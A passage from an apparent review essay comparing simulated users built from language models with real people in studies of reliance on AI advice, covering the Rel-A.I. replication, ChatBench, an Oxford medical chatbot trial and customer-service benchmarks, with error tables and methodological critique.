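$$\text{rate error} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{d,e} |R_{de} - H_{de}|$$

For the effect error, Wang and Hu took every pair of subjects with the same wording. Five subjects make ten pairs, so there are 30 differences to compare:

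$$\text{effect error} = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{e}\sum_{a<b} |(R_{ae} - R_{be}) - (H_{ae} - H_{be})|$$

For example, with weak wording, Phi's rates were 69 points too high for mathematics and 62 points too high for law, but the difference between the two rates was only about 7 points too large.

The next table gives both scores for every simulator and, for comparison, for some simple rules. The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows the average drop in reliance when the wording changed from strong to weak. "Replies" and "probabilities" refer to the two protocols.

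| Simulator or rule | Rate error | Effect error for subjects | Drop from strong to weak wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another sample of 50 people (expected) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 77 |
| Average human rate for each wording | 3.2 | 4.6 | 77 |
| One constant, the overall human average | 27.2 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Phi 3.5, replies, with personas | 20.0 | 17.2 | 47 |
| Mistral Small, probabilities | 22.5 | 8.3 | 32 |
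| Qwen 72B, probabilities | 30.9 | 19.6 | 35 |
| Qwen 32B, probabilities | 35.5 | 20.0 | 32 |
| Phi 3.5, replies | 37.8 | 10.3 | 16 |
| Mistral 7B, replies | 38.3 | 12.4 | 19 |
| Qwen 7B, replies | 42.6 | 12.0 | 10 |
| Qwen 7B, probabilities | 43.5 | 9.1 | 11 |
| Qwen 0.5B, replies | 50.1 | 4.6 | 0 |

Mistral Small has the lowest rate error of the models without personas, at 22.5 points. The constant has an error of 27.2 points, and a simulated user that tossed a coin for every decision would have almost exactly the same error, because the overall human average is 50.1%. All the other models without personas have larger errors than the coin.

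Using the average human rates for strong, moderate and weak wording (86.7%, 54.3% and 9.4%) for every subject gives a much better prediction, with a rate error of 3.2. This is partly circular, because the averages come from the same rates they predict. The appendix to *Rel-A.I.* contains a separate human table, although Wang and Hu write that none is available for testing a correction. It gives another 15 rates, from a pilot that Zhou and colleagues ran with accounting, clinical knowledge, psychology, general trivia and law. The three averages from the main study predict these with an average error of 2.3 points. Someone who had already tested people on a few subjects would therefore have little reason to simulate the next few.

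The pilot also gives a rough check on how repeatable the human results are. Law appeared in both studies, and its three rates differed by only 0.2, 2.2 and 0.8 points.

Among the simulators, the smallest Qwen model has the lowest effect error, at 4.6 points. It never relied on an agent, so it shows no differences between subjects, and its error is the average size of people's differences. The other simulators do worse because they show large differences where people have small ones, or differences in the wrong direction. Qwen 72B, for instance, relied on the strongly worded mathematics agent 53 points more often than on the law agent, while the gap for people was 7 points.

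These small human differences are hard to reproduce even with another human sample. Wang and Hu estimate that if another 50 people played the game, the two human samples would disagree by about 3.5 points, which is not much better than 4.6. Only eight of the 30 human differences are clearly distinguishable from chance under their main assumptions, and all eight compare mathematics or algebra with one of the other subjects. With the lettered options, Qwen 7B got the direction right in seven of the eight. This is weak evidence that it would be useful for screening, because a model with only a general preference for mathematics could do the same. When Wang and Hu tried all 120 ways of assigning the five subject names to the model's results, 12 of them did at least as well.

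The effect of wording is a better test because it is so large. Every simulator that varied its behavior at all relied less, on average, on weakly worded answers. A designer could have learned from any of them that hedging reduces reliance, but not by how much. People's reliance fell by 77 points, while that of the simulators without personas fell by at most 35.

### What personas changed

Wang and Hu also ran the four smaller models with their eight personas. The personas cut Phi's rate error from 37.8 to 20.0 points, the lowest of any simulator, but raised its effect error for subjects from 10.3 to 17.2.

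With personas, Phi's rates of reliance on weakly worded answers in philosophy and world religion were closer to the human rates but further apart from each other. Without personas, Phi relied on these answers 73.4% of the time in philosophy and 92.7% in world religion. With personas, the rates fell to 19.3% and 54.2%, and the gap between the subjects grew from 19 to 35 points. The human rates were 6.2% and 6.8%, a gap of less than one point.

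The same personas brought Phi's response to wording closer to the human one. The drop from strong to weak wording grew from 16 to 47 points, the closest any simulator came to the human drop of 77. Personas therefore made some of Phi's effects more human but not others. Some of the improvement may come from the personas that describe a user who checks answers, but Wang and Hu don't report results for each of the eight personas separately.

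Personas had much less effect on the other models. Based on the published rates, Mistral 7B's rate error fell slightly, from 38.3 to 36.9 points, and Qwen 7B's rose from 42.6 to 45.2. With personas, the smallest Qwen model still looked everything up.

Studies of other kinds of behavior give similarly mixed results. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) repeated 12 classic psychology and economics experiments, none involving AI advice, with ten newer models and four kinds of prompt for each. They scored how well the sizes of the simulated effects matched the human ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than unrelated numbers. The best combination of model and prompt scored 0.29. A separate scale measured agreement with people on whether an effect exists and in which direction. On that scale, giving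 Gemini 3 Flash a detailed backstory raised its score from 0.50 to 0.67 in experiments on judgment but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.20 in games of strategy.

Personas made little difference in some studies. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) compared where people and models click on web pages, apps and graphs, and reports that personas, different sampling methods and step-by-step reasoning had only superficial effects. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) simulated readers of science news. People answered 35.2% of questions correctly, the plain simulator 91.6%, and the simulator with personas 90.2%. The simulator scored 52.9%, much closer to people, once it had a limited memory and could answer "I don't know". Rel-A.I. offers only two choices, and neither lets a user answer from their own knowledge.

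### The question and the agent's label

In the human study, each subject area had its own agent and questions. If people relied more on advice in mathematics, they might have trusted the mathematics agent more, or they might have found the questions harder. Wang and Hu separated these two influences in their simulators by presenting every question with each of the five agent labels, so a law agent might answer an algebra question. They ran this test on Qwen 7B, Qwen 72B and Mistral Small, with 2,700 prompts for each model.

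Mistral Small strongly preferred agents whose label matched the question. With strong wording, it relied on the mathematics agent for 43.2% of mathematics questions and 17.6% of religion questions, and on the religion agent for 20.2% and 49.0%. This preference doesn't appear in the averages over all questions, where it relied on the mathematics agent 32.4% of the time and on the law agent 32.8%. Across the five subjects, a matching label raised reliance by 13.3 points for Mistral Small and 23.7 points for Qwen 72B.

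Trusting a specialist more within their specialty seems sensible, and people might well do the same. It is unknown whether they do, because the human participants never saw a law agent answer an algebra question. They may not have seen specialties at all, since the sample screen in *Rel-A.I.* identifies the agent only as Herman. The specialty label may therefore have given the simulators a cue that people did not have.

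A random mixture of questions is therefore a poor test of whether a simulator uses such cues. If a researcher changed the label on such a mixture, Mistral Small would appear to ignore it. The label would still affect the results if a designer then used the model to compare a general assistant with a set of specialists.

### Reliance on a hidden answer

A simulator that matched all 15 human rates might still not match people's overreliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats overreliance separately from reliance on good advice, but the rates published in *Rel-A.I.* combine the two, and Wang and Hu had no answer key to separate them.

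Hiding the answer also prevents participants from checking it against what they know, which is one of the main ways people avoid being misled. Someone who reads that the capital of Australia is Sydney may know that this is wrong, however confident the chatbot sounds, but participants in Rel-A.I. see only the confident opening. This probably matters even more for a simulated user, since a language model can answer many questions correctly and could reject wrong answers that would fool a person. It can't do that in the game, so a model that matched people here could still differ from them in an ordinary chat.

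The other option in the game does not measure verification either, because participants only said that they would look something up. Actually looking it up takes effort, and some who intended to would probably settle for the chatbot's answer.

The experiment in *LACIE* (2024) avoids both problems. It showed people an AI teammate's whole answer and asked them to accept or reject it. They lost a point for accepting a wrong answer and half a point for rejecting a right one. Repeating this with simulated users would measure their overreliance directly.

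The choice of models also limits the conclusions. Wang and Hu tested open models of up to 72 billion parameters, the largest in a compressed version, and no frontier model. By October 2026 these models were all about two years old. Newer models may do better, but greater ability does not necessarily make a simulated user behave more like a human. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) had seven recent models decide when to rely on an unreliable partner and when to check its work. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best possible choice at all three stages in 96.9% of the scenarios. The students in Jones and colleagues' study gave up right answers more than half the time when a chatbot argued against them, and a simulated user that decides as well as GPT-5.6 Sol would be a poor stand-in for people like them.

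Wang and Hu also lacked individual records for the human participants, so they had to assume that each person's 90 decisions were independent. That can't be quite right, since some people rely on AI more than others. Under a different assumption about how strongly one person's decisions are correlated, 14 rather than eight of the 30 differences between subjects are distinguishable from chance. This changes how many directions a simulator could get right, but it doesn't affect the rate errors, which are far too large to come from human sampling error.

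Wang and Hu's paper is a preprint, and they disclose that AI research agents gave substantial help with both the experiments and the writing. Readers can recompute some results from the published tables, such as the rate errors for Phi, Qwen 7B and Mistral Small. Without repeating the trials, it is harder to confirm that they ran as described. Repeating the later part of the study would take little compute, since the probability and label tests that Wang and Hu documented took about seven minutes on one H100, a high-end AI chip.

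### Other experiments with simulated participants

No other published study appears to repeat a human experiment on AI reliance with simulated users and compare the rates. The closest is *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), which gave language models tasks from earlier experiments on whether people prefer the judgment of an algorithm or a human expert. Its researchers used no personas and were partly interested in how models behave when people delegate decisions to them. They ran the main experiments in 2024 and warn that the results may have changed since.

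Other researchers simulated participants but measured something else. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (2025) had GPT-4 fill in a trust questionnaire 800 times while playing an American respondent. The persona included the respondent's level of trust in language models, so the answers partly repeat the instructions. The Othello study, *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, simulated players to get more conversations to analyze. It did not compare how often simulated and human players accepted wrong advice.

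*Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) found a mismatch much like Phi's. Models instructed to act like people could reproduce human decision biases accurately. But the study also varied the complexity of the preceding conversation to test whether mental load changed the biases. A more complex conversation did not affect people's status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are, and most of the models failed to match this result.

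Repeating experiments may soon take much less work. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that turns a published study into a program for simulated participants. A researcher checks the reconstructed procedure against the original paper before running it. Simulated participants remember earlier questions and answers by default, so a simulated player could answer all 90 Rel-A.I. questions in a row and get used to each agent, as people did. But the tool can't recover what the original researchers never published, such as the wording that went with each question. Its developers also say that simulated runs can't replace human evidence for claims about people.

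## Studies that compare the final answers of real and simulated users

In the trivia game that Wang and Hu repeated, users never saw the AI's answer and could not ask it anything. Two other studies, one using exam questions and the other medical scenarios, let real and simulated users hold whole conversations with a chatbot and then scored their final answers. In both studies, simulated users got more answers right than real users did. Users can end up wrong because they accepted wrong advice, asked a poor question or ignored a good answer, so we can't tell from these scores alone whether simulated users accept less wrong advice.

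All the chatbots and simulators in these two studies date from 2024. Searches found no repeat of either study with newer models, though some research from 2026 helps explain why simulated users do so well.

### Exam questions as conversations

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) turned 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used AI benchmark, into conversations. The questions covered mathematics at three levels, physics and moral judgment. In the main study, 650 paid online workers answered a few questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. About half first answered each of the nine alone, and the rest used the chatbot from the start. Workers earned $5 plus 10 cents for each right answer. They had to send at least one message, and they had to type the question themselves because the page blocked copying and pasting. The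 main study and two pilots produced 7,336 conversations.

The researchers measured AI-alone accuracy, or how often the AI is right when it gets the whole question and no user is involved, by putting each question to each model 50 times. They compared this with user-AI accuracy, or how often users give the right final answer after consulting the AI. The table shows some of the results. Ranges in the last column cover both workers who answered on their own first and workers who went straight to the chatbot.

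| Chatbot and subject | People alone | Chatbot alone | People with chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, high school mathematics | 41% | 85% | 70–73% |
| GPT-4o, physics | 55% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama, high school mathematics | 45% | 64% | 62–64% |
| Llama, physics | 46% | 62% | 67–73% |
| Llama, moral judgment | 79% | 49% | 72–74% |

GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama when the models answered alone, but only 5 to 9 points more accurate when people used them. AI-alone accuracy was also a poor predictor of which questions people would get right, with a correlation of about 0.45. Chang and colleagues estimated that the correlation would have been at least 0.88 if users had been as accurate as the chatbot on each question.

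Of these averages, the ones in the last row of the table come closest to testing overreliance, because Llama was much worse at these questions than the people using it. If people had accepted every answer, and Llama had done no better in conversation than alone, their accuracy would have fallen from 79% to 49%. It fell by only 5 to 7 points, which could be due to chance, so they must have rejected a lot of wrong advice.

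The results for workers who answered before using the chatbot show its influence more directly. With its help, they corrected 54% of their wrong first answers and changed 10% of their right ones to wrong ones. Like the quiz players' 1.7%, the 10% is a share of all right first answers, including those the chatbot didn't contradict, so it isn't an overreliance rate. If the chatbot had given a wrong answer in only a fifth of the cases where workers were right at first, and all the changes to wrong answers had occurred in those cases, workers would have given up a right answer half the time when the chatbot contradicted it. People may also have deferred more on harder questions. In the pilots, workers tended to accept the chatbot's first answer to college mathematics questions without much discussion, so the researchers included fewer of these questions in the main study.

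### A simulator trained on real conversations

Chang and colleagues then replaced the workers with GPT-4o, which they prompted in two steps. The first prompt describes GPT-4o as a human user trying to answer a particular question, shows the question with its four options, and asks for an opening message written "exactly as a real user would". The second prompt includes the conversation so far. If the conversation has answered the question, GPT-4o must return only the letter of its answer. Otherwise, it writes another message, and the program repeats the second step until GPT-4o answers.

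The second instruction may encourage the simulator to accept advice, since it treats the question as settled once the chatbot has answered. A real user might still be suspicious at that point, or might have stopped reading. But GPT-4o can answer many of these questions correctly on its own, so it could choose a different letter from the chatbot's.

The researchers ran this simulator as it was and also fine-tuned a version, training it further on the real conversations about 237 of the questions. They split each conversation into one example for each message the person wrote and one for the final answer, which produced 8,538 examples. In some of the final-answer examples, the person accepted a wrong answer, so the simulator had a chance to learn this too.

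The researchers tested both versions on the other 159 questions. They ran ten new conversations for each question and chatbot, and kept only the questions that at least five people had answered. For comparison, they tested an earlier simulator, IQA-EVAL, which also relies on a prompt without further training. The table shows how well each method predicted people's accuracy on each question. Errors are in percentage points.

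| Method | Correlation, GPT-4o | Error, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama | Error, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, replying with one letter | 0.30 | 31 | 0.21 | 40 |
| Chatbot alone, replying freely | 0.49 | 20 | 0.61 | 20 |
| IQA-EVAL | 0.50 | 18 | 0.43 | 22 |
| Two-step simulator, untrained | 0.41 | 19 | 0.39 | 23 |
| Two-step simulator, fine-tuned | 0.63 | 15 | 0.65 | 17 |

The untrained simulator could not reproduce human mistakes. It greatly overestimated user-AI accuracy, and on far too many questions it was right in every conversation. Its results correlated even less with people's results than those of the chatbot alone, so the chatbot alone would have been a better guide to which questions people would struggle with.

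Fine-tuning raised the correlations by 22 and 26 points and brought the spread of accuracies closer to the human spread. It also made the simulator's opening messages overlap more with the words people used. With Llama as the chatbot, however, the improvement over the chatbot alone was small, from 0.61 to 0.65.

Some of the remaining error is noise, because the main study collected only about seven conversations for each question and chatbot. If 70% of people would get a question right, seven real answers and ten answers from a perfect simulator would still differ by about 18 points on average. The noise is smaller on questions that nearly everyone gets right, so it probably doesn't account for all of the error, but it does mean that an error of 15 points overstates how inaccurate the simulator is.

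The test was also fairly easy because Chang and colleagues held out only questions, so the simulator had trained on the same population of workers discussing the same subjects with the same two chatbots. The results don't show how well it would predict people's accuracy with a new chatbot, which is what most developers would want from it. The scores for separate questions also don't show directly whether the simulator reproduced the small gap between GPT-4o and Llama that appeared when people used them.

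### Simulated patients in the Oxford trial

In a medical trial at Oxford, simulated users again did better than people, and their scores barely tracked people's scores from case to case. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) describes the trial, which ran between August and October 2024 with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant worked through up to two of ten everyday medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a sudden, severe headache during a night out. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they considered relevant. Three groups consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that searches the web before it answers. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly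 a search engine or a health website.

Given the full scenario, the chatbots named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who consulted the same chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right course of action about as often as the control group but were less likely to name a relevant condition.

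The researchers then repeated the trial with GPT-4o as the patient. Their prompt, adapted from earlier medical simulations, described the model as a patient without medical knowledge who had to assess its symptoms with an AI's help. It had to use everyday language, keep its messages fairly short and invent no symptoms. The simulated patient saw the scenario and both questions, opened the conversation, and exchanged messages with the chatbot until it answered the questions. The researchers ran each combination of scenario and chatbot ten times, producing 300 conversations. They had not planned the simulation when they registered the trial, but added it later to help explain the human results.

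| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with a chatbot | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The simulated patients chose the right course of action almost exactly as often as the chatbots alone, so the conversation doesn't seem to have lowered their accuracy. They reproduced part of the human failure to identify relevant conditions, scoring 34 points below the chatbots alone, while people scored at least 60 points below. Bean and colleagues do not report how often a relevant condition came up in the simulated conversations, so it isn't clear whether the simulated patients failed to get the right suggestion from the chatbot or failed to repeat it.

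The simulated patients also varied far less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, they chose the right course of action either in all ten runs or in none. About 60 people saw each combination. If simulated patients choose correctly in every run of a scenario, a developer might conclude that the chatbot is safe for that condition, even though many real patients would still make the wrong choice.

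To test whether simulated patients at least found the same scenarios difficult as people did, the researchers fitted lines predicting human accuracy from simulated accuracy. They report the slopes, not correlations. A slope of 1 means that when simulated patients score 10 points higher on one scenario than another, the line predicts that people will too. A slope of 0 means that simulated accuracy does not help predict human accuracy.

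| Chatbot | Slope for course of action | Slope for conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

A slope can be low even when the correlation is high. If simulated patients scored 0% on five scenarios and 100% on the other five, and people scored 30% and 63% on the same scenarios, the correlation would be perfect but the slope would be only 0.33. The slopes for the course of action may therefore be low partly because the simulated scores were so extreme. The slopes for the conditions show no sign of a relationship, but each line was fitted to only ten scenarios, and the margins of error are wide. The ChatBench correlations are stronger evidence about which items people find hard, because they are based on more than 120 questions for each chatbot.

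### Poor questions, wrong advice and ignored advice

To reach a correct answer with a chatbot's help, a user has to give it enough information, the chatbot has to respond correctly, and the user has to accept the response. A failure at any of these steps can lead to a wrong final answer, but overreliance refers only to accepting wrong advice.

Chang and colleagues looked at questions that a chatbot had answered correctly in all 50 trials on its own, but that a user had got wrong after consulting it. They used GPT-4o to classify what the chatbot had told the user in each of these conversations.

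| What the chatbot had given the user | GPT-4o (over 300 conversations) | Llama (116 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 36% | 23% |
| No clear answer | 43% | 34% |
| A wrong answer | 21% | 43% |

In about two-thirds of the failures with GPT-4o, the chatbot could solve the problem but never gave the user the solution, likely because of what people asked. In 69% of these conversations, the user's first real message was not a close rewording of the question. People often asked a related but different question, or left out information that a mathematics problem depended on. Across the whole study, only 34% of conversations matched the interaction assumed in benchmarks, with the user restating the question closely, the chatbot answering, and the user submitting that answer.

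Overreliance can account for at most 21% of these failures with GPT-4o, and fewer if some users rejected the chatbot's wrong answer and chose a different wrong one. But this figure covers only questions the chatbot reliably answered correctly, which leaves out most of its ordinary mistakes. On harder questions, wrong advice would presumably cause more of the failures.

Some users also reached the right answer on questions that a chatbot alone got right less than 10% of the time. In nearly half of these conversations, the chatbot gave the right answer, probably because of how the user phrased the question. In the rest, users reached the right answer without getting it from the chatbot. Users corrected Llama much more often than GPT-4o. This doesn't necessarily mean that they were more alert when using Llama, because users have more chances to correct a chatbot that makes more mistakes.

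In the Oxford trial, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, but fewer than 34.5% of final answers named one. If everyone who named a relevant condition had heard it from the chatbot, roughly half of the answers that named none came from conversations where no relevant condition came up (about 31% of all conversations). The rest came from conversations where one came up but the participant didn't name it (at least 34%).

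One possible reason is that participants often left out important information at first. This happened in 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, though seven of the 16 participants added the information later. Small differences in wording could also greatly change the advice. Two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which were signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o correctly told one of them, who had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, to seek emergency care. It told the other, who hadn't mentioned this, to lie down in a dark room.

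In this trial, under-reliance on right advice is hard to separate from overreliance on wrong advice, because one answer can show both. If a chatbot suggests meningitis, which is correct, and a tension headache, which is not, a participant who names only the headache has rejected good advice and accepted bad advice. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions participants named, 38.7% were relevant, which is little better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

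### Why accuracy does not measure overreliance

The final score can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose people consult a chatbot on 100 questions. Because some of their messages are vague, it gives them 60 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 replies with no clear answer. They accept 50 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. They find the right answer themselves for five of the eight questions where they reject wrong advice, and for five of the 20 where the chatbot gave no clear answer, so they finish with 60 right answers.

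A simulated user types out every question in full, so the chatbot gives it 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. It accepts them all and finishes with 80 right answers, which makes it 20 points more accurate than people. But it accepts all of the wrong advice, while people accept 60%, so its higher accuracy could be mistaken for better judgment.

A simulator could also score too high because it rejects wrong advice that people would accept. Neither study separates these explanations for its simulator, because Chang and colleagues classified advice only in the human conversations, and Bean and colleagues compared simulated patients with people only on their final answers.

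Other research suggests that simulated users do ask better questions than real ones. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that their messages are wordier and more readable than real users' messages and contain fewer grammatical errors. Such users tend to be easier for chatbots to handle, so tests that rely on them may overstate what a chatbot can do. IQA-EVAL instructs its simulated user to include all the necessary information in each message, which many ChatBench workers failed to do.

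The evidence on how simulated users react to a mistake is more mixed. According to the same comparison, they are more easily satisfied than real users and give chatbots much more positive feedback, which might make them accept more wrong advice. But Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, found that some of them object to mistakes far more than people do. Huang had language models write the user's next message in real chatbot conversations where the assistant had challenged or endorsed something the user had said. Another model judged whether the assistant's position was correct. The table shows how often real users and a simulator running on GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026, doubted, disputed or rejected what the assistant had said, or insisted on their own view, in that message.

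| What the assistant did | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user, judged correct | 19% | 21% |
| Challenged the user, judged incorrect | 24% | 49% |
| Endorsed the user, judged correct | 7% | 16% |
| Endorsed the user, judged incorrect | 12% | 58% |

The last row covers conversations in which the user had made a mistaken claim and the assistant had agreed. The simulator then often argued against the claim it was supposed to believe. An AI model read 20 of these conversations and found that the simulated user corrected its own claim in ten of them, while no real user did. Simulators running on another GPT model and two Claude models also objected more when they met a position judged incorrect, so using a newer or different model may not remove the problem.

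Huang had not planned this analysis in advance, and the judge came from the same model family as the main simulator, so the label "incorrect" may partly reflect that family's own errors or biases. With a Claude model as judge, the simulator still objected twice as often to incorrect challenges as to correct ones. Real users did too, but they objected less often than the simulator. Huang also did not measure whether anyone eventually accepted the assistant's position.

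If the ChatBench simulator behaved in this way, it would reject some wrong answers that people accepted. This should happen less when GPT-4o plays both the user and the chatbot, because both then have the same misconceptions. When the chatbot is Llama, the simulated user will often be right where the chatbot is wrong. The untrained simulator's error was larger with Llama (23 points) than with GPT-4o (19 points), but this is weak evidence because Llama also gives people more wrong answers to accept.

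A simulated user's own ability at a task could raise its accuracy even when there is no advice to accept. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked 2,452 volunteers to judge whether short texts came from a person or an AI. The volunteers saw an AI's explanation that pointed out features to look for but gave no verdict. They were right 51.3% of the time, close to guessing. Shu and colleagues report that language models are good at this task on their own, so a simulated participant that used this ability would be right much more often than the people it was meant to represent.

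### What the released conversations could show

Chang and colleagues released their conversations along with the workers' answers, so other researchers could measure overreliance in them. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) shows how this might be done. It sorted 315 conversations between students and ChatGPT about quiz questions by whether ChatGPT was correct, whether the student followed its advice, and whether the student's answer was correct. In 46 conversations, students ignored correct advice and got the question wrong, and in 13 they followed incorrect advice to a wrong answer. In the largest group, of 66 conversations, students followed correct advice and still got the question wrong. A researcher who looked only at final answers could mistake these students for people who had rejected the advice.

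The study concludes from such counts that the students did not over-rely on AI. But 13 cases could be a small or large share of the wrong advice they received, depending on how often ChatGPT was wrong.

For ChatBench, the first step would be to record which option, if any, the chatbot recommended last in each conversation. GPT-4o's labels from the original analysis are not quite enough, because they only record whether the chatbot's last answer was correct, incorrect or missing. If the chatbot wrongly recommended B and the user wrongly chose C, the user rejected the advice, but the labels don't distinguish this from a user who accepted it and chose B. GPT-4o was also given the correct answer and the user's choice, which could have influenced its labels. The researchers withheld the correct answer for this reason when they extracted answers from the chatbots working alone. A new analysis could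 do the same and have people check a sample of the extracted answers.

Researchers could then calculate people's overreliance and under-reliance. For workers who answered first, they could also calculate the stricter measure, which is based on right answers that people gave up. The data should include enough wrong advice for this. There are about 3,300 conversations with Llama, and if it did as well in conversation as it did alone, it failed to give the right answer in roughly 1,100 of them.

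Running the same analysis on simulated conversations would show how often the simulator accepted wrong advice, but that advice might differ from the wrong advice people receive. A simulator that asks clearer questions than people do would mostly receive wrong advice on difficult problems, while people would also receive wrong advice caused by their own vague questions.

A fairer comparison would give the simulator the real conversations, stopped just before the person answered, and ask it for a final answer. Chang and colleagues mention a similar set-up and call it easier and less realistic than having the simulator hold the whole conversation. Its advantage for measuring overreliance is that the person and the simulator respond to identical advice, so any difference in their answers must come from how they used the conversation. If the simulator's accuracy rises further when it writes its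 own messages, the additional gain comes from asking better questions. The fine-tuned simulator could be tested only on conversations about the 159 held-out questions, because it was trained on the others.

The stricter measure would also require the two-step simulator to answer each question before it talks to the chatbot, which it currently never does. Collecting those answers in a separate run would show how many of the questions it can already solve. The workers got 41% to 45% of the high school mathematics questions right on their own, and GPT-4o got 85%. A simulated user that can already answer about twice as many questions as people needs the chatbot's advice far less, even if its prompt tells it to pretend otherwise.

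## Studies that compare conversations with service agents

AI customer-service agents can look up an order, cancel it or book a different flight, and developers often test them on simulated customers. Researchers have found simulated customers more polite and more forthcoming than real ones, and agents usually succeed more often with them. Few of the measurements directly test whether simulated customers also accept an agent's mistakes too readily.

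### How a service test works

Much of this research uses τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. In one task, the user wants to exchange the desk lamp in an order for the cheapest one available, put any price difference on a gift card, and know how much they will get back. The agent can search and change the shop's database but must follow the shop's policies. A program then checks whether the database matches the one correct outcome and whether the agent gave the user the required information.

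The simulated user is prompted to reveal its instructions gradually, invent nothing, and end the conversation once it has reached its goal. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that this user cannot decide against the goal, so its willingness to go through with the request comes from the instructions, and the test cannot measure it.

These users mostly have a request to make, whereas the people in the earlier experiments had to judge an answer. But the user can't see the shop's database, so they depend on the agent to tell them which lamp is cheapest. The agent may also describe a change and ask the user to confirm it. A user who confirms the wrong change has accepted wrong advice in much the same sense as someone who accepts a wrong answer to a quiz question.

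### Success with real and simulated customers

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 online workers in the United States play the customers in all 165 tasks. Three separate groups each covered every task once, which produced 495 conversations with an agent running on GPT-5.2. The researchers then had 31 simulators play the customers in the same tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, and its highest success rate was 77.8%.

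Other researchers had trained four smaller models to imitate users or behave like people. The agent succeeded less often with these models than with real people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions. One of the models sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used fewer tasks and a more varied group of people. They ran each shop task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and user, and used the number of successes, from zero to five, as a measure of difficulty. They then chose three tasks at each of the six levels, for a total of 18. The participants came from nine groups in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in each of eight groups and 22 in the ninth. Each person did four tasks with the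 GPT-4o agent.

The simulated success rate on these tasks was 50%, and the rate for American participants was 45.2%. This looks like a small error, but it hides larger ones in opposite directions. On the tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated user, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On the tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it managed only 39.0% with people. Seshadri and colleagues therefore averaged the gaps at each difficulty level:

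$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}} \right|$$

Here $s_i$ is the agent's success rate at level $i$, and $w_i$ is the share of human conversations at that level. For American participants the error was 15.1 points.

Some of this error probably comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time will still fail it five times in a row about a third of the time, so the tasks that looked hardest would look easier in a second test, even with the same simulated user. Zhou, Sun and colleagues reduced this problem by sorting tasks by the average success rate across all their simulators. All but one of their general-purpose simulators had calibration errors between 8 and 19 points, compared with about 8 points between groups of people.

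The choice of simulator also affects the agent's score. When Seshadri and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated user, the same agent's success rate on the 115 shop tasks rose from 67.0% to 75.9%. A developer could mistake a difference of that size for an improvement in the agent.

The simulated user represented some people better than others:

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
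|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The difference in success between the two American dialects remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. All the speakers of Standard American English were White and all the speakers of African American Vernacular English were Black, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of other differences between these groups. The differences in success between countries could be due to chance.

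These figures show that a simulator's error depends on which people it is supposed to represent. This may well apply to overreliance too, although the figures don't show whether any group accepts wrong statements more often than another. Reducing the error for one group can increase it for another. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated user to be less polite, its calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. The same instruction moved 11 of the 18 tasks to a different difficulty level.

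### The User-Sim Index

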